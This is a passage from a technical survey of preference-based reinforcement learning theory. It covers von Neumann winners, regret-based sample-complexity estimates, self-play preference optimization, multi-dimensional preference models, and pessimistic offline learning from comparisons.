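For a finite table of states and actions, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm from *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019), by Chi Jin and colleagues. It was the first to achieve regret of order √K when the learner doesn't know the transitions and sees rewards only for the states and actions it visits. Wang and colleagues restate its bound as √(|S|²|A|H³K), ignoring logarithmic factors. Theorem 12 then gives

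K = Õ(|S|²|A|H³/ε²),

with one comparison per episode. The slope α of the link function, which made P2R expensive, doesn't appear, because Algorithm 4 never converts a win rate into a hidden reward. The method also runs in a reasonable amount of computing time.

With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to 5 million episodes. Including the constant 4 from the theorem's formula, which is squared, multiplies this by 16 to give 80 million. Mixing both learners' policies reduces the number to 20 million. At ten seconds per comparison, one evaluator working full time would need about 28 years to judge those 20 million episodes, even ignoring the logarithmic factors.

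The exponent of H is also uncertain. The original paper gives the regret as H|X|√(|A|K), where |X| is the number of states. If |X| counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur, the example has 50 states, and the number of episodes increases by another factor of five.

These figures are worst-case upper bounds, so actual training may need far fewer episodes. The best lower bound that Jin and colleagues cite is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of √|X|, so better algorithms may exist. That lower bound also applies only to a learner's regret against arbitrary rewards. Two cooperating learners don't face arbitrary rewards, and a method that doesn't rely on regret could be faster still.

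### The cost with many states

A table is impractical when there are too many states to visit. A linear MDP instead assumes that the learner knows a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, called features, for each state and action, and that both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear in this vector. The transition probabilities are P(s' | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), ψ(s')⟩, where the learner doesn't know ψ.

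In 2023, Wang and colleagues used an algorithm by Sherman, Koren and Mansour whose regret over K episodes was of order dH²K^(6/7). Because the exponent on K is close to 1, Theorem 12 requires a constant times d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ episodes, so halving ε requires 128 times as many.

Later work has lowered the exponent to 1/2, the best possible. *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gives two algorithms. One has regret of order √K but has to keep an estimate for each of exponentially many policies. The other runs in polynomial time, with regret of order K^(3/4). *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √K.

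A policy's expected reward is linear in its average features, so their method treats choosing a policy as choosing a point from the set of average features that policies can produce. The learner doesn't know this set, because it depends on the transitions, so the algorithm keeps a larger set that contains it and runs a linear bandit algorithm there. For each point the bandit algorithm proposes, a search based on past transitions either finds a mixture of policies whose average features are close to the point or shows that no policy can reach it. In the second case, the algorithm removes that part of the larger set.

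The table applies the formula in Theorem 12 to each bound, with H = 5 and ε = 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors and any constants in the regret bounds.

| Regret bound | Year | Polynomial time | Episodes, d = 10 | Episodes, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dH²K^(6/7) | 2023 | yes | 10²⁸ | 10³⁵ |
| d^(3/2)H³K^(3/4) | 2023 | yes | 6 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| √(d⁷H⁷K) | 2023 | no | 10¹⁵ | 10²² |
| d⁵H^(9/2)√K | 2026 | yes | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10²⁹ |

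The 2026 bound has the best exponent of K, but it also has a high power of d. With 10 features, it requires about a twentieth as many episodes as the polynomial-time bound with K^(3/4). With 100 features, it requires 500 times as many, and its advantage would return only at much smaller values of ε. All of these episode counts are far too large to be practical when each episode needs a comparison. The bounds are useful for showing that the number of episodes grows polynomially with d, H and 1/ε, but they can't help an engineer plan how many comparisons to collect.

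### Do the assumptions fit?

The borrowed bounds require rewards that are linear in the features, and Wang and colleagues prove that the preference game always satisfies this. Let fₖ(s') be the probability that the final state s' beats the final state of learner 2 in episode k. Then

rₖ(s, a) = Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) fₖ(s') = ⟨φ(s, a), Σ_{s'} ψ(s') fₖ(s')⟩.

The vector on the right doesn't depend on s or a, so the reward is linear in φ(s, a) whatever the preferences are. This linearity matters because *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback* (2024) shows that, in a related setting, regret has to grow with the number of states if the rewards have no structure.

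The 2026 algorithm also needs only the total reward of each episode, which suits an evaluator who gives a single verdict at the end. Its theorem assumes that the learner observes this total exactly, but here it observes y, a random bit whose average is the reward. The extra noise is probably harmless because it is bounded and averages to zero.

Two other mismatches are more serious. Liu, Wei and Zhou assume an oblivious adversary, as do Liu, Wei and Zimmert. Such an adversary fixes all the reward functions before the first episode, but in the preference game learner 2 reacts to what learner 1 has done. Both papers also bound the expected regret, while Theorem 12 requires a bound that holds with high probability in a single training run. The last three rows of the table therefore show what Theorem 12 would give if someone extended the regret bounds to reactive opponents and single runs.

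Even an expected-regret bound that allowed for reactive opponents would give a weaker guarantee. It would limit a fixed opponent's win rate only on average over many training runs. In the cycle, for example, a third of the runs might return "always A", a sixth "always B" and half "always C". These fractions match the von Neumann winner's probabilities, so no fixed opponent wins more than half the time on average. But the engineer has only one run, and the policy it returned has a gap of 0.2, 0.6 or 0.4 for "always A", "always B" and "always C" respectively.

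This problem has a solution in the one-step case. Saha and Gaillard report that Gupta and Saha had already used the same reduction in 2021 to prove a high-probability bound of order √(nT).

### What the learners never see

Each learner receives its own trajectory and one bit indicating whether it won. It doesn't see the opponent's trajectory, so it can't distinguish beating an excellent answer from beating a terrible one.

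Suppose learner 1 answers A in the cycle and wins 60% of the time. Learner 2 might be answering B and C equally often, in which case learner 1 would also win 60% of the time with B. Or learner 2 might be answering A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, in which case learner 1 would still win 60% of the time with A but only 30% with B. Because A gives the same results in both cases, learner 1 has to try B to tell them apart.

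An algorithm that recorded both answers could instead estimate M and then compute the winner. That would be the obvious approach with three responses, because M would have only three unknown entries, but with 1,000 responses it would have 499,500. Estimating each entry with a standard error of about 0.05 would take 100 comparisons, or about 50 million in total.

Two bandit algorithms with regret √(nT) can work with far fewer comparisons. The mixture of their policies has a gap of at most 2√(n/T), ignoring constants, which for n = 1,000 falls to 0.1 after 400,000 comparisons. They need fewer because they never learn how most pairs of answers compare, so they finish training without a model of the preferences. If the engineer later changes the set of allowed answers, the algorithms have to play again, unless someone saved both sides of every comparison.

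The guarantee also covers only the average policy. The learners' current policies may keep cycling while their averages converge, so the last policy could be "always B" even after a successful run. Engineers who normally keep only the final version of a model would lose the guarantee by doing so here.

Storing millions of policies is awkward, but in a tabular problem a single policy can replace them. Wang and colleagues run the average policy for N further episodes and count how often it takes each action in each state at each step. The new policy chooses actions with those frequencies. It reaches every final state about as often as the average policy, so it wins about as often. If the average policy is an ε-approximate von Neumann winner, the new one is a 2ε-approximate winner.

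Their lemma gives N on the order of |S||A|/ε², but its proof bounds the error at each step by ε/(2H), which requires H² times as many episodes. In the example with 10 states, this raises the number of episodes from 4,000 to 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The difference is small compared with the millions needed for training, and these episodes require no comparisons.

The counting method doesn't work for a neural network that rarely receives the same state twice. An engineer could train a new network to imitate the saved policies, but the lemma doesn't guarantee how closely it would match them.

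### Checking the result with a challenger

A von Neumann winner is much easier to check than to find. Freeze the output policy π̄ and train a new learner, the challenger, to beat it. The opponent no longer changes, so this is the fixed-opponent problem of the previous section, and any scalar-reward learner can solve it with one comparison per episode. If w is the highest win rate that any challenger can reach, then

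DGap(π̄) = 2w − 1.

Wang and colleagues use this identity in their proof of Theorem 12.

A real challenger only approximates the best response. If its win rate is ŵ and its algorithm guarantees a win rate within η of the best possible, the gap lies between 2ŵ − 1 and 2ŵ − 1 + 2η. In the 10-state example, the tabular algorithm from the section on reward labels needs about H³|S||A|/η² episodes for this guarantee. With η = 0.05, about 2 million episodes determine the gap to within 0.1. By the same rough estimate, training the two learners required 20 million.

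The engineer should then measure ŵ on fresh comparisons, because training results include lucky streaks. If the challenger wins 54% of 10,000 new comparisons, the gap is at least about 0.08, with a standard error of 0.01. The challenger's answers also show where the weakness is, so the engineer knows which comparisons to examine.

If a challenger beats π̄ clearly more than half the time, π̄ is not a von Neumann winner, no matter how the engineer trained the challenger. A challenger's failure to do so is weak evidence that π̄ is one, unless the training algorithm is guaranteed to find a winning opponent when one exists. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks has no such guarantee. Training several challengers from different starting points strengthens the evidence, but they could all miss an opponent that beats π̄.

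The check doesn't depend on how the engineer obtained π̄, so it makes up for much of what the regret bounds for linear MDPs lack. An engineer can run the 2026 algorithm outside the conditions of its theorem and test the policy that run produced. In a linear MDP, the challenger's rewards are fixed and linear in the features, so algorithms with guarantees for ordinary linear MDPs apply.

Wang and colleagues left open whether finding a von Neumann winner, like checking one, can be reduced to ordinary single-player reinforcement learning. The check needs live feedback because the challenger will try outputs that nobody has yet compared with those of π̄. It also works if evaluators judge whole trajectories instead of final states. The challenger still receives a single stable reward per episode, although it may need to remember earlier steps to find the best response.

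## Whole-trajectory preferences and training one policy against itself

The two-learner algorithm works only when evaluators judge the final state. When they judge the whole trajectory, a reward based only on the current state and action cannot represent the learner's chance of winning.

Suppose an agent first goes left or right, reaches the same state s either way, and then chooses X or Y. Evaluators always prefer left-X and right-Y to the other two trajectories, and otherwise have no preference. Against an opponent that produces all four trajectories equally often, X wins 75% of comparisons after a left turn and 25% after a right turn. No single number r(s, X) can equal both. If the learner turned left half the time, X and Y would win equally often in s, so its win rates there would not favour either action.

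The borrowed regret bound also fails. It compares the learner with other policies under the same reward function, but here the average reward for X in s depends on how often the learner turned left, so a different policy would have a different reward function.

Adding the history to the state restores per-step rewards but greatly increases the number of states. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the agent may have to act at about 26 million different histories. If each counts as a state, the tabular estimate from the previous section rises from 5 million episodes to about 3 × 10¹⁹.

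### Optimistic maximum likelihood for equilibria

Wang and colleagues handle this case by modelling the preferences explicitly. The engineer supplies a class P of possible transition models and a class ℳ of possible preference functions, each of which must contain the true one. The algorithm adapts OMLE, the optimistic method behind P-OMLE, to a game:

1. Start with every combination of a transition model and a preference function.
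2. Find the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate, judging each policy under the remaining combination that favours it most.
3. Find the opponent that holds this policy to its lowest win rate, now using the remaining combination that most favours the opponent.
4. Run both policies once and have an evaluator compare the two trajectories.
5. Run a set of exploration policies, often just these two again, and record the trajectories.
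6. Remove the transition models and preference functions that explain the data much worse than the best ones do. Return to step 2.
7. After T rounds, output an equal mixture of the policies from step 2.

The true combination almost certainly survives step 6, so the forecast in step 2 is at least 1/2, the value of the game, and the forecast in step 3 is no higher than the policy's true worst score. If the two forecasts agree, the policy is close to a von Neumann winner. If they disagree, some remaining combination must be wrong about this match-up, and running the match-up helps to show which.

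Theorem 13 bounds the duality gap of the output, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

4ξ/T + c√(d_ℳ β_ℳ/T).

Here ξ limits the total error in predicting trajectories over the T rounds, d_ℳ is the eluder dimension of ℳ, β_ℳ is of order ln(|ℳ|T/δ), and c is a constant. In many settings, including tabular problems and some where the agent can't see the full state, a gap of ε takes

Õ( d_P |Π| ln|P|/ε² + d_ℳ ln|ℳ|/ε² )

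rounds, where d_P measures the complexity of P and |Π| is the number of exploration policies. Wang and colleagues present this as the sample complexity. However, every round runs all the exploration policies, so the number of episodes is larger by about a factor of |Π|. Each round needs only one comparison. As with the two-learner algorithm, the slope of the link function doesn't appear.

The bound depends heavily on how much structure ℳ has. If every pair of trajectories had its own unrelated win probability, the five-step example would require learning about 5 × 10¹⁵ probabilities. Suppose instead that ten known features describe each trajectory, and that the win probability is 1/2 plus a weighted sum of products of one trajectory's features with the other's. The sum-to-one rule then leaves 45 unknown weights. If d_ℳ and ln|ℳ| are both about 45, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes roughly 200,000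 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Wang and colleagues give no running time for this algorithm. Steps 2 and 3 are the obstacle to running it, because both search over policies with memory and over all the remaining models at once. Even with a single known model, step 2 requires solving a game in which each player has to plan for 26 million histories. The theorem shows that a moderate number of comparisons can be enough, but it doesn't give a practical way to use them.

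### Replacing two learners with one

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses neither the models nor the second learner. The second learner is redundant if both learners are identical and start from the same policy. They then face the same opponent and receive the same expected rewards, so if their algorithm is deterministic, they make the same updates and their policies stay identical in every round. The same holds for a randomized algorithm if the learners share their random numbers.

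Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), keeps one policy πₜ and rewards a trajectory by its chance of beating that policy:

rₜ(τ) = the average of M[τ, τ'] over τ' ~ πₜ.

This is the win-probability reward with the learner's current policy as the opponent.

Theorem 2.3 requires a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose regret per round shrinks to zero for any sequence of rewards. It also assumes that the algorithm learns how every policy would have scored against πₜ, and that the policy class contains an equivalent of any mixture of its members. If R is the algorithm's regret after T rounds, the average policy π̄ then has a duality gap of at most 2R/T. Swamy and colleagues prove this through the two-player game, but there is a shorter route. A policy always scores 1/2 against itself, so

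R = T max over π of M[π, π̄] − Σₜ M[πₜ, πₜ] = T (max over π of M[π, π̄] − 1/2).

The gap is twice the quantity in brackets, so it equals 2R/T. For a finite set of policies, Swamy and colleagues extend the result to a learner that sees only the outcome of each comparison. The learner divides each outcome by the probability with which it chose that policy, which makes its estimates correct on average, and the gap still shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

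The condition about mixtures matters for whole-trajectory preferences. In the left-right example, an equal mixture of left-X and right-Y always produces a trajectory that evaluators like. A memoryless policy with the same action frequencies chooses X and Y equally often after either turn, so half its trajectories are bad. Policies with memory avoid this problem because they can base the second choice on the first.

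Swamy and colleagues therefore analyse a version that runs a separate no-regret algorithm at every history. Their scores run from −1 to 1. Converted to win probabilities, the average policy's gap after T updates is at most 4H√(ln|A|/T), where |A| is the number of actions. In the five-step example, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 55,000 updates. But each update needs exact win rates at all 26 million histories, so T doesn't measure the number of episodes or comparisons.

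They also prove a faster rate, of order 1/T, when one policy beats every other policy by at least as large a margin as the margin between any two of the others. This condition can fail even under Bradley–Terry. For example, if three options have rewards of 3, 2.9 and 0, the best barely beats the second, while the second beats the third by a wide margin.

### Updating a uniform policy on the cycle

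For a single response, a standard no-regret update is Hedge, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the total to 1:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) e^(η rₜ(y)).

The step size η controls how far the policy moves. Under the uniform policy on the A, B, C cycle, A has a reward of 0.567, and B and C each have 0.467. With η = 1, the new weights are proportional to e^0.567, e^0.467 and e^0.467, which gives A a probability of 35.6% and B and C 32.2% each.

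| Policy | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | reward of A | reward of B | reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| after one update | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.564 | 0.458 | 0.471 |
| after two updates | 0.379 | 0.308 | 0.313 | 0.561 | 0.449 | 0.476 |

When the policy trains against itself, C's reward rises as A becomes more common, because C beats A. C eventually overtakes A, B's reward then rises as C becomes more common, and the policy keeps cycling. With a fixed uniform opponent, the rewards would never change and the policy would end up always answering A.

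### The average policy and the last policy

The policy does not settle down as it circles. Let π\* be the von Neumann winner, which scores exactly 1/2 against every policy in this example. One update changes KL(π\* ‖ πₜ), a measure of the distance between the two, by

ln( Σ_y πₜ(y) e^(η rₜ(y)) ) − η/2.

The average reward under πₜ is also 1/2, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The change is therefore never negative, so the policy never gets closer to the winner by this measure. The distance starts at 0.087, and every policy at least that far from the winner has a duality gap above 0.037. This bound therefore holds for every policy in the sequence, whatever the step size.

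The average of the policies approaches the winner. With three responses, Hedge's regret after T updates at learning rate η is at most (ln 3)/η + ηT/8. With η = 0.02, about 22,000 exact updates bring the average policy's gap below 0.01.

Swamy and colleagues mention two ways to make the last policy converge. With full information about the rewards, the learner can use an optimistic variant of the update that anticipates the next change in the rewards. If it receives only individual outcomes, it can use a 2023 algorithm by Cai and colleagues, which converges more slowly. The penalty that Munos and colleagues use also makes the last policy converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalized game.

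The practical version of SPO returns the policy that did best on validation data, rather than the average or last policy. When preferences are cyclic, a policy can be called best only relative to an opponent, and using a fixed opponent brings back the problem of choosing one. Training a challenger against each candidate and keeping the candidate that is hardest to beat would match the target better, but it would take much more computation.

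### A queue of recent trajectories

An engineer can add SPO to an existing reinforcement learning program by changing only the reward calculation. The program keeps a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100. An evaluator compares each new trajectory with every one in the queue, and the new trajectory's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The program divides this score equally among the trajectory's H steps, which sped up learning in the experiments. A standard learner such as PPO then updates the policy, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

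Language models need a slightly different procedure, because comparing answers to different prompts makes no sense. The model generates k answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score is its win rate against the other k − 1. If the three answers in a batch are A, B and C, their expected scores are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45.

Human evaluators can't respond after every episode. Swamy and colleagues note that the learner can freeze its policy, collect a batch of pairs and then ask the evaluators to compare them all at once. The no-regret guarantee still holds if the batch size grows more slowly than √T.

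### SPO against a continually updated reward model

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward-modelling baseline that refits a Bradley–Terry reward to new comparisons throughout training. Both methods used the same learner and differed only in how they calculated rewards. Computer programs generated all the preferences, and the tasks were simulated control problems and small choice problems, with no language models.

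The clearest test of cyclic preferences had three options and three groups of simulated evaluators, whose combined preferences formed a cycle. Swamy and colleagues varied the sizes of the groups and trained for 50 million steps. SPO's choices, averaged over the run, nearly matched the von Neumann winner for every set of group sizes. Reward modelling typically ended up choosing a single option. In theory, reward modelling behaves like SPO if the reward is refitted often enough, but more frequent updates made its training unstable.

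In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot's trajectory lost to any trajectory that ended at most 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle. During training, the robot's end position moved around full circles with a radius of about 10. This fits the theory for the average policy, because the whole run covers the circle even though the policy keeps changing direction. The test is only qualitative, because nobody can compute the exact winner. The printed code also gives both trajectories the full score for distance when both end far enough out, so the payoffs don't add up to a constant, although the theorem requires them to.

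When a hidden reward determined every comparison, SPO learned at least as quickly as reward modelling. SPO used 1 million comparisons and reward modelling used 2.5 million, although neither was set up to use as few as possible. At ten seconds each, a million comparisons would still take one person about 1.4 years of full-time work. When the programs flipped some answers at random, SPO matched the baseline in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. A reward model averages out random errors across many comparisons, but this version of SPO doesn't learn a model that could do this.

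In another set of tasks, preferences depended on the whole trajectory. The robot had to earn as much reward as possible over the episode, but no more than a set limit in the last quarter. A robot that earned reward at a constant rate could collect at most four times the limit. SPO consistently exceeded that amount, but reward modelling often didn't. The baseline's reward model scored one state and action at a time, so it couldn't represent the rule. A reward model that scored the whole trajectory might have done better.

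### Comparing what happens from a given moment

SPO gives every action in a trajectory the same share of the score, including actions that had nothing to do with the result. Yu instead has an evaluator compare trajectories at selected times, considering only what happens from then on. The learner generates K trajectories from the same starting state, and at each selected time the evaluator compares every pair still running. An action's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of opponents.

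By then, some trajectories are already in better states than others, so a win may be weak evidence that the latest action was good. Yu trains a second network to predict each result from the two current states, then subtracts the prediction from the actual result. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a 90% chance of winning gives an expected score of 0.8. A win then counts as 0.2 and a loss as −1.8. This reduces noise without changing the average update, provided the network has trained only on earlier batches.

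Comparing all pairs of eight 100-step trajectories at every step would take 2,800 comparisons. Comparing all pairs at only every tenth step would take 280, or 10% as many. Yu reports that this is enough, but that comparing one random pair at every step is not.

Yu's main theorem shows that the average update is exactly an ordinary policy-gradient update with two changes. An action's later reward enters only through its win rate against the trajectories still running at that time, and the update is multiplied by the probability that at least one opponent is still running. If each trajectory has a 10% chance of lasting that long and K = 8, this probability is about 52%. The update therefore improves a separate win rate at each time step, and these improvements need not add up to any single objective for the whole policy.

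The multi-step theory assumes that a hidden reward after time t determines each comparison, so it doesn't cover cyclic preferences or preferences about the whole trajectory. In the left-right example, an evaluator who saw only the second step couldn't tell whether X or Y was better.

Across six environments, Yu found no detectable loss from using comparisons instead of numerical returns at the same time points, but PPO with ordinary rewards did better on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. In all five runs of a small test with a language-model judge, the policies learned a requirement that the hand-written reward left out. But they landed successfully far less often than policies trained on error-free comparisons. Most early attempts failed in similar ways, and the judge's choices between them were close to random.

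### A preference model with several dimensions

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, change the score in a different way. Their method (GPRL) uses a preference model that represents each response as a point in several planes. In one plane, the score of y against y' is

s(y, y') = v₂w₁ − v₁w₂,

where (v₁, v₂) and (w₁, w₂) are the coordinates of y and y'. Swapping the responses reverses the sign. The model multiplies each plane's score by a weight that depends on the prompt, adds them up and applies the logistic function to get a win probability. Three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another form a cycle in which, with a weight of 1, each response beats the next 70% of the time.

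For each prompt, GPRL samples eight responses and, in each plane, calculates each response's average score against the other seven. It rescales the scores in each plane to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then adds them across planes using the model's weight for each plane. This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting one aspect of quality, such as length, at the expense of the rest. If one plane comes to account for much more of the variation than it did at the start of training, GPRL lowers that plane's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

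The rescaling also changes what the policy learns. Suppose X beats Y by 0.8 in one plane, Y beats X by 0.1 in another, and both planes have a weight of 1. X then wins 67% of comparisons. In a group containing only X and Y, the rescaled scores have equal size and opposite signs in the two planes, so they cancel. SPO would make X more likely, but GPRL would not. GPRL can therefore settle on a policy that is not a von Neumann winner, even according to its own preference model.

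Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares each answer with a reference answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Method | Preference model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Bradley–Terry, 8B | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
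| SPPO | general, 8B | 39.45% | 41.64% | 2,385 |
| GPO | general, 2B | 37.74% | 48.25% | 2,582 |
| GPRL | general, 2B | 51.08% | 45.21% | 1,699 |
| GPRL | general, 8B | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

GRPO is a standard online algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. SPPO and GPO train in repeated rounds on estimated win rates. SPPO is a different method from SPO, although they share the same full name. GPRL's lead is large when the metric corrects for length, but less consistent in raw wins. GPO won more comparisons than GPRL with the 2B general preference model, but fewer with the 8B model, where it won only 41.54%. GPRL's 14.59-point lead over GRPO reflects two changes together, a different preference model and a different way of calculating scores. A high win rate against one reference also doesn't measure the duality gap.

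### Can single-player learning find the winner?

Wang and colleagues left open whether finding a von Neumann winner reduces to standard single-player reinforcement learning. SPO seems to provide such a reduction, because it trains one learner on an ordinary scalar-reward problem in each round. However, the reward changes whenever the policy does, so a guarantee for one fixed reward isn't enough.

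A learner that fully optimized its policy in every round would cycle from A to C to B, like the best-responding learners in the previous section, and its average policy would not converge to the winner. Hedge avoids this by taking small steps. PPO also limits its steps, and Swamy and colleagues justify it as an approximation to the algorithm they analyse, but they don't prove that PPO with a neural network has low regret.

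The engineer also can't rely on optimizing a single well-chosen reward, because a fixed reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. If the mixture of A, B and C is optimal, then so is each response alone, as happened when the von Neumann winner was the fixed opponent. Adding a bonus for randomness could make the mixture the only solution, but the engineer would already need to know the winner to choose the right reward.

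Training against a sequence of fixed opponents can work. In fictitious play, an older method from game theory, the opponent in each round is the average of all the learner's previous policies. This opponent doesn't change during the round, so any scalar-reward learner can solve the problem, and the fixed-opponent guarantee applies. If evaluators judge whole trajectories, the learner also needs memory. In the cycle, suppose the learner starts with A and switches to the other response whenever two are tied. Eventually, every six rounds add two As, one B and three Cs, the same proportions as in the von Neumann winner. After N rounds, the average policy has a gap of 0.2/N.

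Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges in every finite two-player game of this kind. This answers the open question in principle, at least for problems with finitely many states and actions. But the worst-case bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of policies, and each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem with new comparisons against the latest average. SPO needs a learner with a stronger guarantee, but it converges at that learner's rate and makes only one small update per round.

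## Learning from a fixed dataset with a scalar reward

P2R and the two adversarial learners need new trajectories and comparisons as they run, so none of them can run on a fixed dataset without modification. An offline algorithm has to choose a policy using only existing data, which usually contains far more evidence about some policies than about others.

### Coverage and lower confidence bounds

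The basic theory comes from problems with numerical rewards. Take one prompt with K possible responses and a dataset of n records. Each record holds a response written by a data policy ρ and a reward between 0 and 1. The coverage ratio of a target policy π is

C = max over y of π(y)/ρ(y).

If π always gives the same response y, then C = 1/ρ(y). C is 2 if half the records contain y, and 50 if 2% do.

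The obvious method, picking the response with the highest average reward in the dataset, can fail when some responses are rare. Suppose response X appears 500 times with an average reward of 0.7, and 500 other responses appear once each, with a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. About 250 of these will have an average of 1, so the method picks one of them, even though its true mean reward is only 0.5.

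Pessimistic algorithms avoid this by ranking responses by a lower confidence bound. Let r̂(y) be the average recorded reward of y and n(y) the number of times it appears. The bound is

L(y) = r̂(y) − b(y), with b(y) = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n(y)) ).

Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every response's true mean r(y) lies within b(y) of its average. With δ = 0.05, b is about 0.10 for X and 2.2 for a response that appears once. X therefore scores 0.60, while the others score at most −1.2.

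The guarantee takes one line to derive. Let ŷ be the response with the highest lower bound, and let y be any other response. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y) = r̂(y) − b(y) ≥ r(y) − 2b(y).

So ŷ is worse than y by at most 2b(y), which depends on how often the dataset contains y and not on how often it contains ŷ. Since n(y) is about n/C,

r(y) − r(ŷ) ≤ √( 2C ln(2K/δ) / n ), approximately.

This holds for every y at once, so the algorithm does nearly as well as any response that the data cover well, without needing a target chosen in advance. Without the penalty, the same argument gives an error of b(y) + b(ŷ). The second term can be large because the response with the highest average often has few records. A guarantee for the method without the penalty therefore requires good coverage of every response it might choose.

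To see how much coverage matters, suppose there are 10,000 records, 100 possible responses and δ = 0.05. The reward is a win against a fixed opponent, and the target response wins 75% of the time.

| Coverage ratio | Records of the target | Largest loss | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.058 | 69% |
| 50 | 200 | 0.288 | 46% |

The error is five times as large at a ratio of 50, and reducing it to 0.058 would take 250,000 records instead of 10,000.

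Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that no algorithm can achieve an error of lower order than √(C/n) when C is at least 2. When C is below 2, the best response makes up more than half the dataset, so choosing the most common response has an error that shrinks exponentially with n. With S different prompts, they obtain an error of order √(S(C − 1)/n) + S/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Language-model datasets often have only a few records per prompt, so S is nearly as large as n and this bound is useless. Algorithms for such data must assume some structure shared across prompts.

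### Comparisons measure differences

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend pessimism to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the outputs of a language model's second-to-last layer. Their algorithm fits the weights by maximum likelihood, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over all weights close enough to the fit.

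A comparison measures only the difference between two rewards, so counting how often a response appears can be misleading. Suppose a dataset holds a million comparisons of A with B, a million of C with D, and no others. Each response appears a million times, but the data can't show whether A is better than C. If the responses share no features, ranking them all requires comparisons that connect them, directly or through other responses. Drawing both responses in each pair independently from the same policy eventually connects them.

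Zhu and colleagues deal with the unknown constant in the reward by subtracting a reference vector v from every response's features. In their example, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them gives information only about the second weight. If v is zero, uncertainty about the first weight makes the penalty enormous, although that weight adds the same amount to both rewards. Setting v to (1, 0) removes this uncertainty from the penalty. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the dataset as v.

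For a target policy with average features φ̄, the error is then of order

(1/α) √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖,

where α is again the smallest slope of the link function and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the feature differences x in the dataset. (If some direction is missing from the data, a small constant added to Σ keeps the formula finite.) The last factor measures coverage. It is large when few comparisons help to separate the target from the reference.

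Zhu and colleagues also show that pessimism can be essential. In one problem with four responses, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward falls short of the best achievable expected reward by at least 0.1 on average at every dataset size n, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n.

As in P2R, the number of comparisons grows with 1/α². If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor is 26, which is about the same increase as raising the coverage ratio from 2 to 50 would cause. If rewards lie between 0 and 5, the factor is 23,000.

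The theorem for pairs seems to understate 1/α². It uses the slope at R, but two rewards between −R and R can differ by as much as 2R. Zhu and colleagues use 2R in their theorem for rankings split into pairs. When R = 2.5, using 2R instead of R raises 1/α² from about 200 to 23,000.

### Whole trajectories need more coverage

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the linear assumption and allow the reward to depend on the whole trajectory. Their algorithm works with any class of candidate rewards that contains the true one:

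1. Find the candidate that gives the recorded comparisons the highest likelihood.
2. Keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best.
3. For each policy, find the candidate under which its expected reward exceeds that of a reference policy by the least. Choose the policy for which this smallest advantage is largest.

The reference policy again removes the unknown constant. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the policy that produced one side of the comparisons as the reference. Its advantage over itself is zero under every candidate reward, so the learned policy's advantage over it is at least zero under every candidate. With high probability the true reward is one of the candidates, and the learned policy is then at least as good as the reference policy.

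For a target policy π with coverage ratio C over whole trajectories, the expected reward of the learned policy falls short of π's by at most the order of

(1/α) √( C ln(N/δ) / n ),

where N measures the size of the candidate class. The error can be much smaller if the candidates have a lot of structure. What matters is how far a candidate can be wrong about the target's advantage over the reference while still fitting the recorded comparisons.

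Covering whole trajectories is much harder than covering single steps. If the data policy takes the target's action half the time at each of ten steps, the ratio is 2 at every step but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the trajectory. Single-step coverage is enough in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, but Zhan and colleagues prove that it isn't here, even when the hidden reward is a sum of rewards for each step.

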